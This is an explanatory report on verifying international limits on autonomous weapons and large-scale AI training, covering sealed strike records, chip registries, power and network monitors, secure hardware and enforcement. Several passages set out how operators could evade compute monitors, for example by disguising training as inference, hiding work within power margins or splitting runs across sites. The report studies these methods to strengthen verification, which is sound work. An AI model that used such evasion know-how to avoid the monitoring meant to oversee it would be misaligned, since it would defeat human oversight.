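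Armies would resist such an inspection because greater transparency could make them less secure. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September 2026 that nothing in the expert group's report requires states to share source code or training data. Even if an army allowed the inspection, it could load a different version of the software after the inspectors left.

Test records might be the best evidence available before a war. An army that meant to rely on Drone B would want to test it in rain, smoke and forest with nobody approving the strikes, and the logs would record hits that no operator had ordered. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argued that a large programme of this kind would be difficult to hide. But Drone A's ordinary missions produce much of the same information. If operators approved 990 of the last 1,000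 targets that the software proposed, the army already has a good idea of how Drone B would perform.

On the battlefield, inspectors could look at how quickly a weapon strikes after its target appears. A person needs a few seconds to study a picture and decide, so a strike half a second after a vehicle comes into view suggests that no person made the decision. Altmann also suggests watching swarms. If 60 groups of drones manoeuvre independently and the army has a dozen operators, software is probably making some of the decisions. Neither clue is conclusive, and engineers can program a delay to hide the first. A drone that hits its target after losing its radio link isn't conclusive evidence either, because it may only be finishing an attack that an operator ordered.

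### National reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of Drone B would want to know how often and in what conditions it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, and whether the army's plans allow for those errors.

A good review can stop an unlawful weapon before an army buys it. But SIPRI (2015), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, warned that reviews of autonomous features need complex tests and a lot of money. Practice also varies between countries. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) used a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine states, all Western.

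Reviews are a weak way to check on other states. The protocol does not require a government to publish a review, and the reviewers work for the same government that wants the weapon. Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States and Turkey. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, recorded that some participants in the autonomous weapons talks thought the duty arguably binds them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines the same question, along with who must carry out a review and what it must cover.

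A review also goes out of date when the software changes. If lawyers approve a drone in March and its software is updated in June, their report is little help in judging the new version. A treaty could require each state to tell an international body which version it reviewed, under what conditions that version was tested, and who approved it. A later investigation could then expose a false statement, though the state's report would not prove that the review was honest.

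### Sealed records of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way for an army to prove human control without giving its enemy useful information during a war. For Drone A, it would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. Software computes a hash of the record, which is a short code that comes out differently if anybody alters even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
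3. A recorder at the station stores the hash and the time. Its inventors call it a "glass box" because its design is public. A similar recorder on the drone stores a copy of the hash and the time of the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty body collect the hashes from time to time, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors pick some attacks, at random or because they are suspicious, and ask for the records. They compute the hashes again and compare them with the stored ones.

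If the command came at 14:03:10 and the shot at 14:03:14, and the hashes match, the army did not invent the record afterwards. The records could also show how carefully operators made decisions. For example, an operator who approved 40 strikes in five minutes spent less than eight seconds on each, on average.

A drone that blows itself up destroys its recorder, so it would have to send its data to the control station just before the attack. Enemy jamming could block that transmission and leave a lawful strike with an incomplete record. Altmann expects the equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons. That is plausible for a large drone worth millions of dollars, but less so for one that costs a few hundred.

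The bigger weakness is that an army could fly Drone B without a recorder and never declare it. Inspectors would notice only if they could connect that drone to a particular attack. An army could also let software choose every target and have an officer press the button. Altmann accepts that researchers still have to study ways of cheating and test the equipment. The inspectors would also depend on governments to hand over records of attacks that might be war crimes, and a refusal would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a violation.

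Diplomats have recently moved further from such a scheme. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the expert group's July 2026 draft still required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. Those requirements would have given negotiators a basis for rules on records. The final report dropped both, along with references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

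The chair also removed a paragraph on manufacture. In a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", while "should" could weaken existing obligations. He left the subject for future negotiations.

### Demonstrations and exchanges of practice

An army could invite foreign officers to watch Drone A operate. They would see it find a target, wait, and attack only after an operator approved. This would show that the army has a working procedure for human control and trains people to follow it, but it would not show whether the drone also has a mode that attacks without approval.

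Altmann suggests borrowing from European agreements under which states observe each other's military exercises and exchange photographs and basic data about their tanks. If states exchanged similar data on remotely controlled weapons, inspectors could compare the weapons they found at a base with those declared. An undeclared type of drone would then be a violation regardless of what its software did.

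Exchanging practices requires less openness. The expert group's draft of December 2025 encouraged states to compare their legal reviews voluntarily, while allowing for national security and commercial secrets. Government experts have already held such meetings, which can help a careful government improve its tests. But a state that intended to cheat could describe its procedures as well as an honest one.

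### Investigating an attack

After a suspicious attack, investigators could collect wreckage, interview witnesses and ask for any sealed records. Without records, they may never learn whether a weapon chose its target by itself. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before, and that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had chosen a target by itself, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to confirm each attack. Three years later, Altmann wrote only that early autonomous weapons may have been used there.

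The December draft left investigations to the state whose forces had carried out the attack. An internal inquiry can access everything, including the code, but other governments have little reason to believe a favourable result. Some delegations were wary of even modest outside involvement. In September the chair shortened one paragraph of the report to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

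Independent groups can do some of the checking. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a research project run by campaigners, as the mine treaty's de facto verification system. Drones would be harder to monitor this way, because a newly laid mine is itself evidence of a violation, while the wreckage of Drone B looks like the wreckage of Drone A.

### Limits that inspectors can measure

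Drafters could avoid some of these problems by limiting physical features. If a treaty allowed autonomous drones to fly for at most 20 minutes, inspectors could check the battery instead of the code. They could check range and the number of warheads in much the same way.

Such limits on flight time are only loosely connected to the harm, since a drone can kill the wrong person in its first minute. An army could also launch 72 drones one after another, each flying for twenty minutes, to cover the same valley for a whole day. And unless the limit also applied to remotely controlled drones, which often need to fly for hours, inspectors would again have to determine whether each drone was remotely controlled.

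A limit on the types of target a weapon may attack addresses the harm more directly but is harder to check. The ICRC proposes allowing only targets that are military by nature, arguing that a civilian bus carrying soldiers may go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Hardware sometimes gives evidence about targets. A drone whose only sensor detects radar signals cannot look for people, and a charge that scatters small fragments suggests that it was designed to hit people. But if a drone has a camera, its list of targets is in the software.

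Monitoring large data centres would not fill this gap because, as Baker and colleagues note, small models are often enough for narrow military tasks. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects detailed regulation of mobile devices, such as weapons, to face "severe political challenges", and is more optimistic about checks in data centres.

### Live face recognition by police

Police face recognition presents the same technical problem. One camera over a station entrance may only record, while an identical one beside it compares every face with a watchlist. A passer-by cannot tell them apart, and the police can switch on the matching software from an office. The EU's ban also depends on timing, because it covers live identification but not later searches of recorded footage, which have separate rules.

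The inspectors are in a much stronger position, though. A judge can order a police force to produce contracts, logs and emails, and punish it for refusing. Under the EU AI Act, police must also notify the national data protection authority each time they use live identification. A log entry with no matching approval is therefore evidence of a violation, without anyone having to examine the algorithm.

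Courts are best able to check police use of face recognition when the police use it openly. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won an appeal against South Wales Police, who had scanned crowds from marked vans. The police acknowledged using face recognition, so the judges did not have to establish that. They found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

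Journalists have uncovered secret uses. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that police in New Orleans had been receiving live face-recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years. A city ordinance allowed them to use the technology only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes. In Sweden, press reports that officers had used Clearview AI, a face-search service, led the data protection regulator to investigate, and in 2021 it fined the police 2.5 million kronor. These cases show that outsiders can find violations, but they don't show what share of violations outsiders find.

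A court ruling may also change less than it appears to. In January 2020 the Kenyan High Court suspended a national biometric identity system, but the government later said it would continue to register people, according to the AI Now Institute's *Regulating Biometrics*. Courts can be slow, too. Biometric Update's *Ryder Review calls for biometrics regulation through new, comprehensive legislation* recounts that police in England and Wales built up large fingerprint and DNA databases after a 2001 change in the law, and that only a legal challenge slowed this.

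### Is a ban worth having if states can cheat?

No known method would reliably catch an army that secretly prepared Drone B. Supporters of a ban argue that it would still change what most armies do. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, none of which have compliance measures. Stigma can also affect states outside a treaty, as it did when the United States limited landmines without joining the treaty that bans them.

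Armies are large and depend on contracts, manuals and training, so a secret programme needs many people to keep quiet. A lawful programme can create a lot of evidence, as American rules show. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon must report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. It must also notify Congress when it waives its own directive on autonomy in weapons. If the United States joined a ban, legislators could use the same reports to check compliance.

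Training rules are less developed. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on American policy, identified a gap in the rules for using autonomous weapons and proposed filling it with requirements for certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Officers trained under such rules would at least know when an order broke them.

Opponents reply that a ban nobody can check restrains only the states that keep their word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that arms control has no outside enforcer, so states generally rely on reciprocity. But a state cannot respond to a violation it has not detected. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for this objection. More recent evidence comes from a UN debate in May 2023, in which a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat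 different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons could protect civilians, and calls a ban counterproductive.

The supporters' examples are weaker than they look, because armies could easily do without expanding bullets and blinding lasers, while autonomy is much more useful to them. When an enemy jams the radio link, Drone A becomes useless but Drone B keeps working. An army at war would be strongly tempted to change the setting, and might do so without any secret programme beforehand.

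Because that change is easy, a cheat also has less to gain. Sauer notes in *Stepping back from the brink* that the hardware and software are widely available, often commercially. An army that had obeyed the ban and owned thousands of Drone As could convert them soon after an enemy broke it. The cheat would still have a head start in testing and tactics, which could matter a great deal in a short war but much less in a long one.

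A partly verifiable ban is therefore poor protection against a surprise attack, and governments that fear such an attack would have to keep preparing defences. The ban could do more to limit open sales of autonomous weapons. The ICRC warns that those designed to attack people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Manufacturers that want to sell such drones widely have to advertise what the drones can do, so a government could enforce a ban on these sales without inspecting the drones' code.

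## Checking limits on large-scale training and deployment

Limits on large-scale AI training are easier to check than a setting in a drone's software, because the chips need a lot of electricity and a large building with visible cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track compute, since algorithms and data take up far less space and electricity has many other uses. Inspectors would establish where the chips are and what they were used for, then check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

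### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips a training run needs is its total number of operations divided by the number one chip can do in the time available. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server, they draw about 45 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, needs about 320 chips.

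Newer chips reduce these numbers. NVIDIA says its Rubin chip does 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with less precise 8-bit numbers. It also says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of these chips, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. The table assumes 90 days and 40 per cent use throughout.

| Size of run | H100-class chips | Rubin chips, 16-bit | Rubin chips, 8-bit |
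|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 8,000 chips, 20 MW | 1,800 chips, 4.6 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 chips, 0.45 MW | 80 chips, 0.2 MW | 18 chips, 0.05 MW |

The last column is optimistic, because developers usually do some of the calculations with more precise numbers.

All of these runs would need only a small share of the largest data centres' capacity. In September 2026 the largest in operation was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment. By November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The 45-megawatt run would use less than 5 per cent of Colossus 2's power. If Colossus 2 were filled with H100s, it could finish that run in a little over four days, and a run of 10²⁴ operations in about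 an hour.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would let inspectors ignore most universities and small businesses, but a limit of 10²⁴ would not, because 80 Rubin chips would be enough to reach it, and they fill only slightly more than one of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. Someone evading the limit could use even fewer chips by training for longer, since a nine-month run takes a third as many as a three-month run. Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs is growing by about 1.4 times a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, though a government that wanted a secret model might accept the extra cost.

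### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide inspection into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, confirming that it obeyed the rules, looking for undeclared work at known data centres, and looking for undeclared data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of cheating at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, the cheat will build a hidden site, and the chance of detection will be about 30 per cent.

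The same researchers describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it observes | Who observes | What is ready | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, models and data a chip uses | The chip, which signs records for inspectors | Limited versions on some AI chips | Designs that rivals trust, and possibly millions of new chips |
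| Network taps | Data moving between chips or out of a site | Devices that both sides have examined | Basic networking parts | A complete device, tested against attack |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Inspectors' meters and a trusted computer cluster | Probes that work on single chips | Trials on thousands of chips |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know | An international body or foreign government | Could start with little preparation | Protection from the whistleblower's own state |
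| Interviews | What staff say when asked | Inspectors | Could start with little preparation | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Messages, purchases, satellite images and informants | Each state's agencies | Already in use for other purposes | Evidence that other states can check |

If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 12.5 per cent of the time. But some layers could fail together. For example, a government with a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until much more research has been done.

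Scher and Thiergart cover many of the same methods and estimate how soon each could be ready. They conclude that states could verify many agreements even at short notice if they allowed enough physical access, though most of the more technical methods need years of development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements and finds that many of the same measures recur.

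### Finding and counting the chips

A chip registry is the simplest starting point. Scher and Thiergart thought states could set one up in less than a year. Owners would report every AI chip they held, its location and any sale. Inspectors would count the chips at each site, check the identifiers of a random sample against the registry, and leave cameras to show whether anyone moved chips between visits. New chips are the easiest to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

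Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) put sales through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. If a registry missed 1 per cent of those, the missing chips could complete six simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 90 days. Inspectors could not find them by visiting only the best-known companies, because Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

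As computing capacity grows, the old chips will gradually make up a smaller share of it. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, a registry of only new chips would cover about 60 per cent of all capacity after one year and 84 per cent after two. The unregistered chips would be as powerful as before, though, so the registry would protect much better against a secret project that had to match the leaders than against one that only had to exceed a fixed limit.

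Chips could also help report their own locations. A server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make another computer answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take two to four years, and doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a capable state.

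Outsiders can learn a lot about large sites without any access. Epoch AI studies satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

These estimates are much too rough to check a limit on training. About 80 per cent of the time, the estimated power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 946 megawatts could easily be wrong by 200 megawatts, more than four times the power of the 45-megawatt run. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach at least 100 megawatts, and in March 2026 its list covered only about 26 per cent of global AI capacity. Satellite images also do not readily show whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary servers. Scher and Thiergart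 therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings.

Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could supply further evidence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), their billing records and other existing data already cover the main things a regulator would want to monitor. Regulators could also require these companies to verify who their customers are, as banks do. But a customer could split a large job between companies in several countries, so the companies or their governments would have to compare records.

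### Re-running samples of declared work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips did. An operator could declare a harmless training run and use the time for a forbidden one. Inspectors can test the declaration by repeating small parts of it:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model and gives inspectors a hash of it, the same kind of short code that could seal records of drone attacks.
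2. Inspectors later choose some of the intervals between saved copies at random.
3. The operator supplies the saved copies, code and data for those intervals to a computer cluster that both sides trust.
4. The cluster repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and reports whether the results match.

Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations is divided into 100,000 intervals and the operator has invented 5 per cent of them. Inspectors who check 60 intervals have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. They would repeat 0.06 per cent of the work, which about 20 H100s could do in 90 days.

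The results only have to match approximately, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. A forger might exploit that tolerance, so Baker and colleagues want additional tests for invented records. Governments would also have to build the trusted cluster. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared work happened, not whether the chips also did other work.

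### How much work a power meter can account for

Every operation uses energy, so a site that uses more electricity than its declared work needs may be hiding something. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide without making the total look suspicious. In simplified form:

hidden operations ≤ [D × (r₁ − r₀) + E] / h

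D is the number of declared operations, and r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy that each could plausibly need. E is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and h is the least energy a hidden operation could need. Hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

Suppose an operator declares 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors know only that each needs between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. The operator uses 0.8 units for each and has 0.2 units left over. If hidden operations use 0.5 units each, the leftover energy is enough for 4 × 10²⁵ of them, even if the inspectors know the overheads exactly.

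On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, so the meter ruled out almost no hidden work. The limit can exceed declared capacity because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. It fell to 5.9 per cent of capacity if inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed and the operator accepted the strictest set of other restrictions.

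If the same six per cent figure applied to a site with 946 megawatts of H100s, the operator could hide about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. This amount grows with the size of the site, and Epoch AI found that the record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Inspectors therefore also need evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing.

### Trials that recognised training from its power use

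Training a model and running a finished one (inference) draw power in different patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models excluded from its training data.

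*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) then tested the software against four ways of disguising training as inference. This was a useful advance, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had noted in April 2026 that researchers had not systematically tested such detection methods against deliberate evasion. The software detected at least 99 per cent of the samples for three of the disguises. It detected only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, but a second test raised this to at least 98 per cent.

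Kimpson's own trial in November used an approach that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. The monitor used recordings of permitted work as a baseline and raised an alarm at anything that looked different, so inspectors did not have to predict every way of disguising prohibited work. On a single H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

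The recordings are the weak point of Kimpson's method, because inspectors have to make them on the operator's own chip. If inspectors fail to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor will raise constant false alarms and they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may miss later training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with disguised training of their own. An alarm would show only that the chip did undeclared work, which might have an innocent explanation.

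Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Leading developers train across thousands of chips, and a probe on each would be a lot of equipment to install and protect. A meter on the building's power supply would be simpler. In a large training run, the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm.

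*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power data. From five minutes of readings, its monitor detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Only one of eight kinds of disguise worked well. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but the monitor still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs over a whole day.

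That disguise also made training less efficient. In small experiments, it took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result, so hiding a run of 10²⁶ operations might need enough hardware for about two to four such runs. This is the most encouraging result so far for inspectors, but it depends on artificial data. Real data centres contain batteries, cooling systems and many jobs running at once, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. The obvious next step would be a trial at a working data centre, which companies could offer without waiting for a treaty.

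### Watching and restricting the network

Network monitoring gives inspectors different evidence, because it records the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of everything that passes and sends inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors can later choose hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced that data.

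The chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number checked. With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on total traffic, so it is the same for a site that handles a million messages and one that handles a billion.

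The device is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret training out of the building. It would not stop the training itself, or stop the operator from using the model inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is very little compared with the cost of a large data centre, and a government or a safety institute could pay for it now.

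A cruder method restricts the network. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates. At two bytes per weight, one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights is about 2 terabytes, whereas 100,000 words of text take up less than a megabyte. Slow connections would therefore let the groups answer customers' questions but make it impractical for them to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

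These groups would be useful against a run of 10²⁶ operations but not against one of 10²⁴, because 128 Rubin chips could do the smaller run by themselves in about eight weeks. The restriction would also obstruct image and video services, and new training methods may need less communication.

### Chips that record their own work

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. A chip with secure boot starts only if its basic software is an approved version. That software could sign a certificate for each job, identifying the code and data that produced a model or answer. It could also require a regularly renewed licence, so that chips on a hidden site would stop working once their licences expired.

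Inspectors would have to trust that nobody had broken the chip's security, and such features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high official certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable technologies. A state that wanted to cheat could spend billions of dollars looking for more. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

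Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a separate security processor next to each AI chip and sealing both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could add these boxes to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart expected development to take one to two years and mass production and installation another year, compared with three to five years for AI chips with equally good security built in. But each rival government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the processor or the box.

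### Keeping commercial and military secrets

A data centre may hold valuable model weights and military work, so inspecting one involves the same trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control.

One way to protect secrets during an inspection is to have a computer examine them and output only the result. The inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, called a trusted cluster, so it knows that they run the tests correctly. The operator controls the building's exits and communications and supervises the inspectors, so it knows that only a short result leaves, such as whether a model passed. The cluster could check compliance with a training limit, or the results of a safety test, without revealing the model's weights.

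Confidential computing does something similar inside a chip. Each side encrypts its information and releases it only to a program that both have examined. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests without exposing the model or the test questions. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions, so the pilot supports the claim that the procedure works more than the claim that it would keep secrets from a hostile state.

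Cankaya and colleagues tried to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. Their device splits the light in the cable that carries hashes to the inspectors, so the operator receives an identical copy and can confirm that it contains only hashes. To stop the operator from sending hidden messages, the device also replaces parts of the traffic that are normally free to vary, using random numbers that both sides help generate.

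A registry would still show foreign governments where important data centres are, which could help them choose targets in a war. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Governments might be more willing to share data centre locations than model weights, since satellites can already find the largest sites.

### What employees and spies could reveal

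Secret data centres, like secret weapons programmes, depend on many people keeping quiet. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so that year is 87 per cent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and threaten all of them with the same punishment.

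A treaty could give whistleblowers a confidential way to contact inspectors, along with money and asylum. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their accounts. These methods need no new technology and can reveal kinds of cheating that sensors would miss. They are probably the best available protection against hidden data centres until a registry is working well. But nobody knows how effective they would be in a country where people could go to prison for years for reporting a secret project.

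Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission. This evidence is less useful for convincing a third country, because the agencies may be unwilling to reveal how they got it, but it can still help inspectors decide where to look.

### Checking deployment

A treaty could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they deploy it to millions of people. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the model in use was the one that had passed. They could not rely on sending test questions to the publicly available service, because the operator might recognise the questions and handle them differently, and could also be running other copies privately.

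The methods for checking training can be adapted to check deployment. A trusted cluster could take a random sample of recorded questions and answers, run the approved model on the same questions and compare the results. A mismatch could mean that the operator had replaced the approved model or removed its safeguards. Operators would have to store enormous numbers of conversations, including customers' private ones, so people outside the AI industry would also have reason to care how well the system protected confidential data.

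None of this would work well for small deployments. A criminal group or an intelligence service can do damage with a few chips and a copied model, and their power use would be within the margin of error for a large site. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights of dangerous models inside closely monitored data centres. That could work for new models whose developers cooperate, but it is too late for models whose weights are already public.

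### Cheaper training and scattered chips

Developers do not need to put all their chips in one place. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Eight sites with 1,000 Rubin chips each could jointly do a run of 10²⁶ operations, and each site would need only about 2.5 megawatts. This is another reason to track chips instead of buildings, and it may force inspectors to monitor fairly small data centres.

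Training after pre-training is even harder to limit. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for this training, which about eight Rubin chips could reach in 90 days. Some of it is also hard to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and developers train it to favour the best ones, so much of the computation is the same as that used to answer customers. It might be hard to tell the two apart from power readings, although re-running the declared work could still expose a false description.

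The hardest problem is that the compute needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling. Suppose better algorithms cut it each year to a third of the previous year's level. After four years, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A developer could then train a model with that ability in 90 days on about 100 of today's Rubin chips, and better chips would reduce the number further.

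To keep a dangerous ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved. But even a fixed limit covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds. Governments could raise the limit if a treaty were meant only to supervise the most advanced models, but not if it were meant to prevent a particular ability.

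States could slow the fall in costs by restricting research on more efficient training, as MIRI's draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check compliance with such restrictions, and warns that others could misuse the same methods. Compute monitoring would detect some of this research, because large experiments need many chips, but it would be much less useful for detecting research that can be done on a small computer.

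Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. In their view, verification can ensure that governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If defenders needed more time, states could also limit the production of AI chips. This would be expensive, but fairly easy to check while so few factories can make the chips.

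## Enforcement, withdrawal and states that stay outside

Inspectors may find a secret training run, but only other governments can punish the state behind it. A government that is thinking of cheating will therefore consider how likely others are to notice and what they would then do. In the simplest model, it complies if

p × L > G

A treaty deters a state from cheating when pL > G, where p is the chance that others catch it, L is the loss they would impose, and G is what it gains by cheating. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, p must exceed 25 per cent.

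If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any one year, their chance is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²) over two years and 27 per cent over three. Inspections would barely deter a three-year project and would not deter a two-year one, because its expected penalty is only 7.6.

The model assumes that governments judge a gamble by its average result, that they know the figures, and that the chance of detection is the same every year. It also assumes that a government keeps what it gained by cheating even after others catch it. This is partly true of AI, since inspectors can seize chips but engineers remember what they learned. The least realistic assumption is that punishment always follows detection. If other governments act only half the time, p must exceed 50 per cent, which the same inspectors would need seven years to reach.

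A treaty can make punishment easier to justify by treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation. Other governments could then respond even if inspectors never got inside a suspicious building. Baker and colleagues point out that governments already presume the worst of a state that obstructs nuclear inspectors.

Detection also has to come before the advantage is irreversible. If a two-year project produces cyberweapons that make other governments afraid to punish their owner, L falls to zero when the project ends, and discovering it in the third year is too late. Other governments had 13 years between the inspectors' report on North Korea and the country's first nuclear test, but a training run can be over in three months.

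### Responses to a violation

Governments have responded in at least seven ways to states that broke a treaty, stayed outside one or seemed to be building a dangerous weapon. The table's last column covers the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto the Council's decisions.

| Response | Precedent | Result | Against a permanent member |
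|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | American complaints about a Soviet radar from 1983 | The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar | Can work, but slowly |
| Loss of treaty privileges | Syria's loss of its vote in the chemical weapons treaty | Little cooperation until the government fell | Possible, but mild |
| Trade measures | The Montreal Protocol's ban on imports from non-members | Every UN member eventually joined | Can work if it needs the trade |
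| Sanctions | Sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme | Iran accepted limits in 2015; the United States left the deal in 2018 | Possible without the Council, but costly for everyone |
| Export controls on chips | American controls on sales to China since 2022 | China has fewer advanced chips and is building its own industry | Works while it depends on foreign suppliers |
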